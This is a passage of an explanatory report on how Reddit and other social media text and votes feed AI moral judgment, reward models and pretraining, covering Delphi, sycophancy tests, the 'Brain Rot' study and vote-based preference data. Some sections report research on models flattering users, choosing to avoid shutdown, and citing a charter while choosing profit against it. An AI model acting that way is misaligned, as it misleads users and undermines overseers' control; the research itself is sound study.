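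The 16% figure includes people who kept their verdict and only lost confidence, so it isn't the share who would vote differently. Influence on the forum could be stronger, since participants in the experiment had committed to a verdict before they saw anyone else's. Either way, 300 matching verdicts in a thread can't be counted as 300 independent judgments. A shift towards the majority isn't necessarily a mistake. Chen and colleagues point out that learning that others disagree can prompt people to think again, though the experiment can't show whether their second answers were better.

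### The forum compared with other Americans

Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021, with 11 million comments that gave a verdict. They read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma. Online workers used the list to label 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest.

The most common type, in 44% of posts, was doing something that a friend, partner or relative disapproved of. Commenters were most lenient towards people who had failed to do what someone else expected of them, blaming the poster in 24% of verdicts, compared with an average of 31%. They were harshest on cheating (45%), lying (43%) and being judgmental (43%), all of which they condemned more often than deliberately hurting someone (39%). People post when they are unsure whether they did wrong, so the plainest cases of cruelty probably never reach the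 forum. The order therefore doesn't show that people think lying is worse than hurting others.

For these figures, the researchers gave more weight to verdicts with more upvotes. Counting every comment equally gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that weighting by votes has little effect on comparisons between posts, but it could still exaggerate how much people agree. If it turned every 70–30 split into something like 90–10, the posts that looked worst before would still look worst.

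The researchers then compared the forum with people outside it.

| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Redditors' and online workers' verdicts on the same 5,090 posts | 0.59 |
| How common each of the 29 types was, on the forum and in stories from a representative sample of Americans | 0.73 |
| How harshly people judged each type, on the forum and in those stories | 0.68 |

The 0.59 correlation comes from the most direct test of the verdicts, and it means that one group's verdicts account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Only three or four workers judged each post, and averages from so few people are noisy, which would lower the correlation. But the researchers chose equal numbers of posts that the forum had cleared, condemned or split over. This gave the verdicts a wider spread than they have on the forum, which would raise the correlation.

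For the other two comparisons, 510 people chosen to match the US census each described a time when they had worried that they were in the wrong. The 0.73 shows that the forum's dilemmas resemble the ones other Americans report. (The researchers had to discard some answers that ChatGPT had written, including identical stories about a birthday party, so invented stories turn up in surveys as well.)

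It is easier to read too much into the 0.68. A separate group of 144 people judged the stories, so the figure doesn't show that the representative sample would have agreed with Reddit's verdicts. It also compares averages for whole types of dilemma. Two groups could agree that lying is usually worse than missing a family dinner and still disagree about whether Ruth should apologise. The forum therefore seems to be decent evidence of what kinds of behaviour Americans condemn, but much weaker evidence of how they would judge a particular case.

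### From community verdicts to Delphi

Researchers soon turned the forum into data for AI. *Scruples* (2020) collects 32,766 of its stories with 626,714 judgments. The researchers counted how many commenters gave each verdict, rather than keeping only the official one, and used the shares to estimate the chance that a member of the community holds that opinion. This preserves disagreement, but the estimates are rough because half the stories have eight judgments or fewer. If eight randomly chosen members split four against four, the true share who blame the poster could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

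Delphi, a much more ambitious project that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, gave a moral judgment on almost any situation a user typed in. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, held 1.7 million examples, but none of the judgments in them came from the forum's votes. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the original Delphi paper, the examples came from four existing datasets in which paid online workers had made the judgments. By far the largest, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), took 30,000 situations from the titles of posts on the forum, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account", and used neither the stories in the posts nor the community's verdicts.

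The developers took a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on questions about everyday common sense, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. The resulting model, Delphi, learned to label a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, and to add a short comment. It could handle some changes of context. For example, it called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

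*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Delphi's developers, reports that Delphi's answers agreed with those of online workers 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen before. GPT-4's answers agreed 79.5% of the time. Some of that gap must come from Delphi's training on more than a million examples of the same kind, since GPT-4 answered without any.

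The public quickly found the other 7%. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to Delphi's website got it to make racist and sexist statements and to approve of genocide. Delphi also judged that spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents was okay but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything. Delphi's high average score did little to prevent this, because people who test a system in public don't choose typical questions.

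In the later paper, Jiang and colleagues measured one of these failures. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all statements, and 6.1% of those about people's wealth or class. When the researchers added the word "should", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned something about how the world treats poor people as well as how the workers thought it should treat them. The researchers also found that Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated white Americans, where the researchers knew who they were.

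The researchers based Delphi on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for patterns in them. Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct those judgments, because widely shared opinions can be prejudices. Jiang and colleagues tried two such corrections. Retraining Delphi on worker-checked answers to 78,131 questions from the website's visitors cut the share of rights it rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. Adding ten explicit moral rules, such as a rule against killing, improved accuracy by 3.7 points on extreme questions but reduced it by 2.0 points on ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide".

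The main objection, from *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), is that even a diverse and representative collection of judgments only describes what people think. A system that uses the collection to answer new questions is telling its users what is right, whatever its developers call it. This seems correct, and it applies equally to a model trained on the forum's own verdicts. Rawls's later method is closer to the idea of considered values because it lets people revise their first judgments, which the workers who labelled Delphi's examples had no chance to do.

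### Language models and the crowd's verdict

People now bring such dilemmas to chatbots, and researchers often use the forum to check the chatbots' answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven language models the full text of their 10,826 posts and the forum's definitions of its labels. They measured the models' agreement with the official verdicts using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement.

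| Who judged | Not the asshole | You're the asshole | Agreement with Redditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76% | 17% | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | −0.52 |

GPT-4 cleared almost exactly as many posters as Redditors did, but its agreement with them was only 0.34, so it must often have cleared different people. A developer who checked only the totals would have thought that GPT-4 shared the forum's standards. GPT-4 was fairly consistent with itself, scoring 0.85 when the researchers asked it twice. All these models are now several generations old, so the comparison is more useful as a lesson in method than as a guide to current chatbots.

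The models did better as a group than individually. The more of them that judged a poster not at fault, the larger the share of commenters who had done the same. Their individual quirks probably partly cancelled out.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the forum to test language models for flattery. Eight models were given 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment cleared them. On average, the models cleared 42% of the people the forum had blamed, with a range from 18% to 65%. In one case, visitors to a park with no bins had hung their rubbish on a tree. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up after themselves, while a human commenter said they should have taken it home. The paper also found that existing datasets of human preferences reward this kind of flattery.

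Treating every such disagreement as the model's error assumes that the commenters mostly agreed with each other. Suppose 55% of them blame a poster and 45% clear her. The top comment will probably blame her, and a model that clears her will count as a flatterer even though nearly half the commenters agree with it. (Forum votes used as labels for a reward model hide disagreement in the same way.) The comparison also assumes that commenters had heard enough of the story, and that early votes hadn't settled the result. Even if these assumptions held, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, doubt that matching human judgments is an adequate test of moral reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and a model could learn to predict a crowd without acquiring that ability.

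A model can be tested for flattery without using the crowd's verdicts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes giving a model the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view. In one example, someone is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. If the model answers "not the asshole" to both the child and the mother, its answers contradict each other, because on the forum that label means the other person is to blame. This is a fairer test than comparing the model's answers with the crowd's, as long as the model may also answer that nobody is at fault.

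The same test would be worth giving to people. If Ruth and the cyclist each posted their story to readers who saw only that one, the forum might well clear them both. Some of what looks like flattery in a chatbot could be the ordinary result of hearing one side, and we can't tell how much without a human comparison.

### What changes people's minds

"Am I the Asshole?" records people's judgments but not whether they would keep them after hearing a good objection. Another Reddit forum, r/ChangeMyView, comes closer to recording that. People post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, others argue against it, and the poster publicly awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their view.

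*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examines one-to-one exchanges from 2013 to 2015, drawn from 10,181 posts on social, moral and political subjects. The researchers used a language model to identify which of Schwartz's nineteen values each comment supported or opposed, then measured how far apart the poster and the challenger were on the values both had mentioned.

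Over a whole conversation, a difference in values one standard deviation larger was associated with about 32% lower odds of a delta. The first exchange alone showed no reliable link. The researchers also compared the poster's opening values with those the challenger usually expressed in other threads. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference was associated with 8% lower odds. Successful challengers didn't depart from their usual values any more than unsuccessful ones did. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh conclude that people persuade best when they start out fairly compatible with the poster and bring out what they share as they talk.

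Persuasion could also have caused the alignment. The measure for the whole conversation includes the poster's later comments, and someone who has just accepted an argument may well repeat the values in it. Successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6, which gave both people more chances to mention the same values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the study is observational and treat the model's labels as approximations of what people value.

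An exchange that ends in a delta can still reveal more than the poster's original opinion. Suppose Ruth posts that the council should scrap the cycle lane, and someone replies that two disabled bays outside the pharmacy would solve her mother's parking problem. If Ruth awards the reply a delta, she has given up her opinion about the lane but not her concern for her mother.

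## What language models pick up from social media text

A language model trained on Ruth's thread should get better at predicting what people on the town forum write about cyclists. It might also start to write like them when someone asks it for something else. An ideal chatbot helping Ruth with her letter to the council could predict how her neighbours would react to the word "parasites" and would leave it out. Knowledge here means how well a model can predict what people think or write, and behaviour means what it writes or chooses in its own role as an assistant.

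A model that learns to predict insults well through next-word training can also produce them. The "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which *R²A* (2026) summarises, is one explanation of how such a model can still rarely insult anyone. On this account, pretraining gives a model the capacity to imitate many kinds of writer, and later training and the user's request determine which kind it imitates. A model could then be able to imitate an angry commenter very accurately but rarely do so unless someone asks.

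### Predicting what a community thinks

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, did an early test of what models learn from posts. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another copy on the same number by Republicans. They guessed each user's party from the politicians the user followed. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" for the Democratic copy and "liar" for the Republican copy.

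The researchers then had each copy complete phrases like this 1,000 times for each of 30 public figures and social groups, and used a classifier to score the completions as positive, neutral or negative. Americans had rated the same 30 from cold to warm in a national survey in April 2020. The scores matched the survey on which party felt warmer toward a given figure or group 97% of the time.

The 97% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, partly because it comes from the best of four phrasings. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 21 times, and searching the tweets for each name and averaging their tone was right 28 times. About two-thirds of the completions the researchers checked were copies of tweets in the training data, so the models were working partly as a search tool. The study shows that partisan tweets reveal whom each side likes, the kind of opinion partisans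 express openly. It doesn't test whether a model can recover the views of people who keep quiet, or of those who follow politicians from both parties. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) nevertheless proposes CommunityLM as a way to map partisan worldviews.

A model can also learn something about people who write nothing by training on what they read. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, an early Google language model, on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They measured how likely each copy was to fill a blank with a word such as "necessary", then compared this with how that outlet's audience had answered the matching survey question. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. Predictions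 were better for audiences that followed the news closely. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in answers. The result also doesn't show that the news caused people's opinions, because people choose outlets they already agree with.

These models are now outdated, and newer ones can learn directly from survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that this greatly improved predictions of how groups answer surveys, including for groups and topics missing from the training data. Mao, Tao and Wang (2025), in *MindVote*, object to judging models by surveys, because surveys strip away the social context in which people form opinions. They instead tested how well 15 models predicted opinions on social media. A model that does well on this test could still be wrong about people who never post.

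Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating people. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), models with only pretraining match human behaviour better than their finished versions do, and the gap has grown across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Training on survey answers can also fail to capture the differences between people. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o and a model fine-tuned on survey answers both gave essentially every simulated person the same answer to one question, although real people's answers varied substantially. Both models were right 79% of the time on that question, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the minority's answers were missing.

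### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether tweets change a model's behaviour. They made two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public tweets (a token is a word or part of a word). One set held tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison set held tweets of over 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. Ruth's insult is short enough for the popular set, but its 210 votes are less than half the number required.

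The researchers continued pretraining four existing chat models on one set or the other, then briefly trained them on instruction-following examples. They tested the models on school science questions, on finding information in long documents, and on harmful requests, and gave them a multiple-choice personality test. For harmful requests, a higher score means the model complied more fully. The researchers also repeated most of the tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B after training it on randomly chosen tweets and on ordinary web pages. All scores run from 0 to 100.

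| Llama 3 8B | Before | Long, unnoticed tweets | Ordinary web pages | Random tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long documents | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" on the personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | – | – | 75.7 |

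Popular tweets did the most damage on every measure. In the paper's main comparison, between the two selected sets of tweets, reasoning fell from 72.1 to 57.2 and compliance with harmful requests rose from 68.0 to 88.8.

But much of the change happened without the popular tweets. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on long tweets that nobody had liked, which is about half of the total rise. Ordinary web pages produced about half of the fall in reasoning and half of the rise in harmful compliance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that even harmless new training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The fair way to measure what popular tweets add is therefore to compare their effects with those of the other training texts. Compared with random tweets, they lowered Llama's reasoning score by about 10 more points and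 raised harmful compliance by about 6 more.

The psychopathy result also appears in only one of the four models.

| Model | Reasoning: unnoticed → popular tweets | Harmful compliance: unnoticed → popular tweets | Psychopathy: before / unnoticed / popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 |
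| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 |

All four models reasoned worse after training on popular tweets, so that finding seems fairly solid, though the drop in the other three was between a quarter and a half of Llama's. The psychopathy results are too inconsistent to conclude that viral tweets make models psychopathic. The score barely moved in Qwen2.5 7B, and both sets of tweets lowered it in Qwen3 4B. Even in Llama, it didn't rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. It was 39.7 with none, 29.4 when they made up half of the mixture, and 74.1 at 80%.

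Xing and colleagues also separated length from popularity. When they selected tweets by length alone, short ones raised harmful compliance by 29 points compared with long ones, while selecting for popularity alone raised it by only 6. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, with a drop of 17 points compared with 10 for shortness. In most of the reasoning failures, the model gave an answer without working through the problem. A model recently trained on thousands of very short texts might well do that, whatever the texts were about. The size of popularity's effect is harder to explain, and the study leaves the question open.

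The sample was only four models, all small by current standards, with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose score on the science questions (without step-by-step reasoning) fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on popular tweets. They don't report its score after training on other tweets, so any further training could have caused the fall. The share of popular tweets in the training data was also extreme. Only about 3% of tweets in the original collection had more than 500 reactions, and a mixture that was half popular tweets lowered Llama's reasoning score by less than 3 points compared with a mixture that had none.

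Still, the damage was hard to repair. After the researchers trained the affected Llama on 50,000 instruction examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the tweets, its reasoning score remained about 17 points below the original model's. They interpret this as lasting damage, but they tested only general-purpose repair data, not the much larger training runs that AI companies use.

### When toxic text helps

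AI developers often filter toxic pages out of their pretraining data to try to prevent bad behaviour, but filtering also removes information the model could have learned from. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. A filter based on a toxicity classifier would also repeat that classifier's mistakes, such as flagging harmless posts in African American English.

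In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on the same clean web text with different amounts of text added from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, when the models continued passages about minority groups.

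| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Before preference training or steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. Afterward, it was much less toxic than the clean-text model. Steering means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it writes. Li and colleagues found that toxic text was easier to detect from the internal activity of models trained with 4chan data. Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts less.

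Here the knowledge and the behaviour came from the same text, and later training used the knowledge to suppress the behaviour. But toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and fine-tuning on example answers left the two models almost equally toxic. The models were very small, and Li and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective, so the toxicity results reflect what that tool flags.

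The two studies don't contradict each other. Xing and colleagues added tweets to finished chat models, which disturbed the models' existing safety behaviour. Li and colleagues added 4chan text at the start of training and trained for good behaviour afterwards. Together, the studies suggest that when a developer adds social media text may matter as much as how bad the text is.

Developers can also keep bad text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes experiments in which researchers used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence during pretraining, then prompted the model with only the "good" marker. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) identify the individual words in training text that contribute to toxic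 output and reduce their influence. With either method, a model could learn from Ruth's thread that people call cyclists parasites without learning to call them that itself.

### Whether later training erases what came before

The models in the Brain Rot study were trained on the tweets last, which gave the tweets an advantage over what the models had learned earlier. Most social media text is used near the start of training, and developers train the model a great deal more afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) tested how much of the early influence survives that later training.

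The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision and chose either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between two actions, such as accepting being shut down or avoiding it. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training.

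| Pretraining text | Situations that the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same training as assistants. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. So the early influence lasted. In an odd echo of Li and colleagues' result, the model with extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up *better* behaved than the one with ordinary text. (When the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm could persist.)

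The questions had only two possible answers, which is very different from what an AI agent does at work. The later training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, so it barely addressed the behaviour the researchers were measuring.

That last point may explain why a newer study reached a much gloomier conclusion. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over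 the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

Yet the model could still recite the charter in conversation, and it endorsed the rules about as often as before. In a related experiment, a smaller model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning about which crew to send, then chose the more profitable one anyway. It could still state the rules after training had changed its behaviour.

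These results fit together if later training overrides the early behaviour it directly contradicts and leaves much of the rest. Two other papers also suggest this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns linked to character traits appear within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and that later training changes how the traits are expressed without erasing the patterns. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models trained on desired values from the start kept an advantage after further training on chemistry lessons, although their scores fell.

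For a forum such as Ruth's, this means developers can probably train a chatbot to stop calling people parasites, because that behaviour is easy to anticipate and write examples against. They are less likely to notice and correct a subtler habit, such as treating whoever writes most as speaking for the whole town. Nobody seems to have tested how long a habit like that lasts.

### From a damaged model to the people who wrote the text

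The Brain Rot study gives little support for the idea that people who write popular tweets are careless or cruel, even though training on their tweets made a model reason worse and comply with more harmful requests. Both sets of tweets were mild, with average toxicity of 0.05 for the popular ones and 0.03 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1. The popular tweets were angrier and more negative, but the jump in harmful compliance came mainly from short tweets, and people write short tweets for many reasons. Ruth, for example, can reason well about disabled bays, but her six-word comment doesn't include that reasoning.

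The two sets of tweets also differed in how readers had reacted to them, and engagement-based ranking had affected who saw them. The same person could have written tweets in both sets. A model trained on the popular set learns from posts selected by readers and a ranking system, which may not represent what even their own writers had to say.

*Alignment Pretraining* provides a clearer example of good values leading to bad behaviour. Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining text made the models choose the bad action less often. Some of that discussion is science fiction, but some comes from researchers who describe how AI could deceive people or seek power because they want to prevent it. Their warnings may have helped teach models that behaviour. Text that reflects badly on its writers can also improve a model, as when training on abusive 4chan posts made Olmo easier to detoxify.

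The predictions of a model trained on a community's posts are better evidence about that community than the model's behavior is. The two copies of GPT-2 correctly predicted which party admired Anthony Fauci. But those predictions describe what people posted, and researchers needed a survey to find out whether people who hadn't posted agreed.

Researchers could get closer to the writers' values by training two copies of a model on posts by the same people, one on posts written with visible votes and the other on posts written without them, matched for length and topic. If one copy produced more contemptuous text, the votes would be a likely cause. The researchers would still have to ask the writers which set of posts they would stand by.

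## Forum votes compared with preferences collected by asking

Developers can take preference data from forum votes, which cost almost nothing, or pay people to compare chatbot responses. They use both to decide how chatbots should behave, although neither method measures values directly.

### From votes to labelled pairs

In Ruth's thread, "Cyclists are parasites" has 210 votes and a careful request for two disabled bays has 12, so a developer who uses votes as labels would mark the insult as the better response. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns a score, *r*, for each comment through the formula introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry formula:

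P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose the reward model first scores the insult 0.5 and the careful request 1.5. The formula then gives a 27% chance that readers prefer the insult. Since the insult got more votes, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3. Training then raises the insult's score and lowers the request's. The penalty falls to 0.13 once the insult scores two points higher than the request.

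The formula uses only the difference between the two comments' scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the reward model learns which comment is better but not whether either is good. If every comment under a post is contemptuous, the model still learns to score one of them highest.

Ordinary labels also ignore the size of the lead. In a Reddit example from *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024), someone asks why recipes contain so much sugar. A comment explaining that sugar balances rich ingredients got 101 votes, and three others got 15, 14 and 9. An ordinary label is the same for 15 votes against 14 as for 101 against 9. *VPO* instead estimates the chance that people prefer the first comment as (*v*₁ + 1)/(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 2), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two comments' vote counts. This gives 91% for 101 against 9, but only 52% for 15 against 14.

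The new estimates helped a 7-billion-parameter Llama model much more than Pythia, a smaller model. After ordinary training on Reddit votes, Llama beat its earlier version in only 42% of comparisons, so the training had made it worse. Using the new estimates raised its win rate to 52%. Pythia's barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.4%.

The estimate still assumes that each vote is a choice between the two comments, although a reader can upvote both or see only one. Also, a Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a score of 12 could come from 12 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 112 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

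Such divisions matter more for values than for recipes. Suppose that 60% of voters are drivers who like one comment about the cycle lane, and 40% are cyclists who like another. The drivers' comment wins on vote totals. If a researcher asked each person separately and used every answer as a label, the formula would score the drivers' comment higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. It would produce the same gap if everyone in town were nearly indifferent but leaned slightly towards the drivers' comment. In all these cases, a language model trained towards the higher score learns to write what drivers like.

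### The Stanford dataset's timing rule

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset to make vote labels more trustworthy. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later. Suppose Ruth posted her insult at four o'clock and someone else posted the careful request at nine. Her lead of 198 votes might mean only that more people saw the insult, so the researchers would exclude the pair. If the careful request came first, they would keep the pair, because the insult gained its lead despite having less time to collect votes.

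Under this rule, the first comment on a post can never be labelled the better one in a pair, because there is no earlier comment for it to outscore. If first replies tend to be shorter, a reward model could learn to score short answers lower partly because of the rule. The rule also can't remove every advantage of visibility, since a late comment that gets a few quick votes can rise to the top of the page and stay there.

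The researchers chose forums where people value answers for being helpful and the answers have some objective basis, though one of the 18, r/ChangeMyView, hosts moral and political arguments and supplies about 11% of the pairs. The researchers warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and Western, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. A model that predicted these votes perfectly would therefore be much better at predicting which baking advice Reddit users find helpful than what they think is right.

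Models can predict the votes fairly well from the text, so the votes are far from random. The dataset's creators reached 72.8% accuracy with a three-billion-parameter model, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.2% with a Google model. But this accuracy measures only how well a model predicts the votes, and a model that had learned the forums' biases would also score well.

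### Votes that follow other votes

Reddit shows people a comment's score before they vote on it. To measure how much a visible score affects votes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly changed the early ratings of comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. After a fake upvote, the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

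An experiment on Reddit had almost the opposite result for comments. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked their scores four days later. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but did not clearly raise those of comments. A downvote lowered the final scores of posts by 5% and those of comments by 37%.

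The difference may come from how the two sites order comments. The site Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered them by time, while Reddit orders them by score. A downvote on Reddit therefore also moves a comment down the page, where fewer people see it, and the Reddit experiment can't separate this effect from readers following earlier votes. Either effect would distort the labels used to train a reward model. Suppose two comments would each have finished with about 20 points. If one gets an early downvote and loses 37%, it finishes with about 13, and the other is labeled as better. The timing rule doesn't prevent this, and the Stanford researchers acknowledge that their labels might have been different if people had voted without seeing the scores.

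If early votes were random, as in these experiments, the errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. On a real forum, early voters may be the most active members, and herding would then give their tastes extra weight. Muchnik and colleagues also found herding in stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not economics or information technology. Votes may therefore be least independent on some of the subjects where people's values differ most.

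### Votes as a stage of training

Anthropic researchers Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of training a reward model on forum votes before training it on human ratings, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Good human ratings were expensive, and they wanted the model to need fewer of them. They built 5.8 million comparison pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better version of a passage was the one editors had restored after suspected vandalism.

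The researchers scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Without the extra point, 210 upvotes give a score of 8, and 12 and 13 upvotes both give 4, so answers with 12 and 13 upvotes would not form a pair. The researchers used only Reddit forums that they believed had good data, and they excluded "Am I the Asshole?", where people vote on moral verdicts, because it overlapped with one of their tests.

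This extra stage helped large models learn from small sets of ratings, and it helped more when the labels were simple. Askell and colleagues compared ranked pairs with a simpler version that marked each text "good" or "bad". There, the reward model learns to mark the better comment "good" and the worse one "bad", without having to place both on a single scale. They then trained the models on summaries, common-sense questions and ethics problems. Models that had started with the simple labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 pairs of this later training, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

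Their explanation is that a model trained on a forum's full ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this with 676 invented symbols in an arbitrary order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly they learned the second, and models given the most scrambled version did worse than models with no early training. Carrying over only a rough sense of good and bad answers was safer. This suggests that the finer details of a forum's ranking are specific to that forum, and that a model shouldn't treat them as people's general preferences.

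Training on votes alone also worked poorly. A model first trained only to tell better texts from worse ones usually did worse later than a model without that training. The training helped only if the model was also trained to predict the words of the better text. Askell and colleagues suspect that without this second task, the model learns trivial cues such as length.

### How forums compare with curated data

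*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. Researchers from Alibaba and Fudan University trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, using 800,000 pairs from each site. For comparison, they included ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on curated data. The table shows how often each model scored the better of two responses higher. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

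| Training data | Choices made by chatbot users | Questions with a right answer | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
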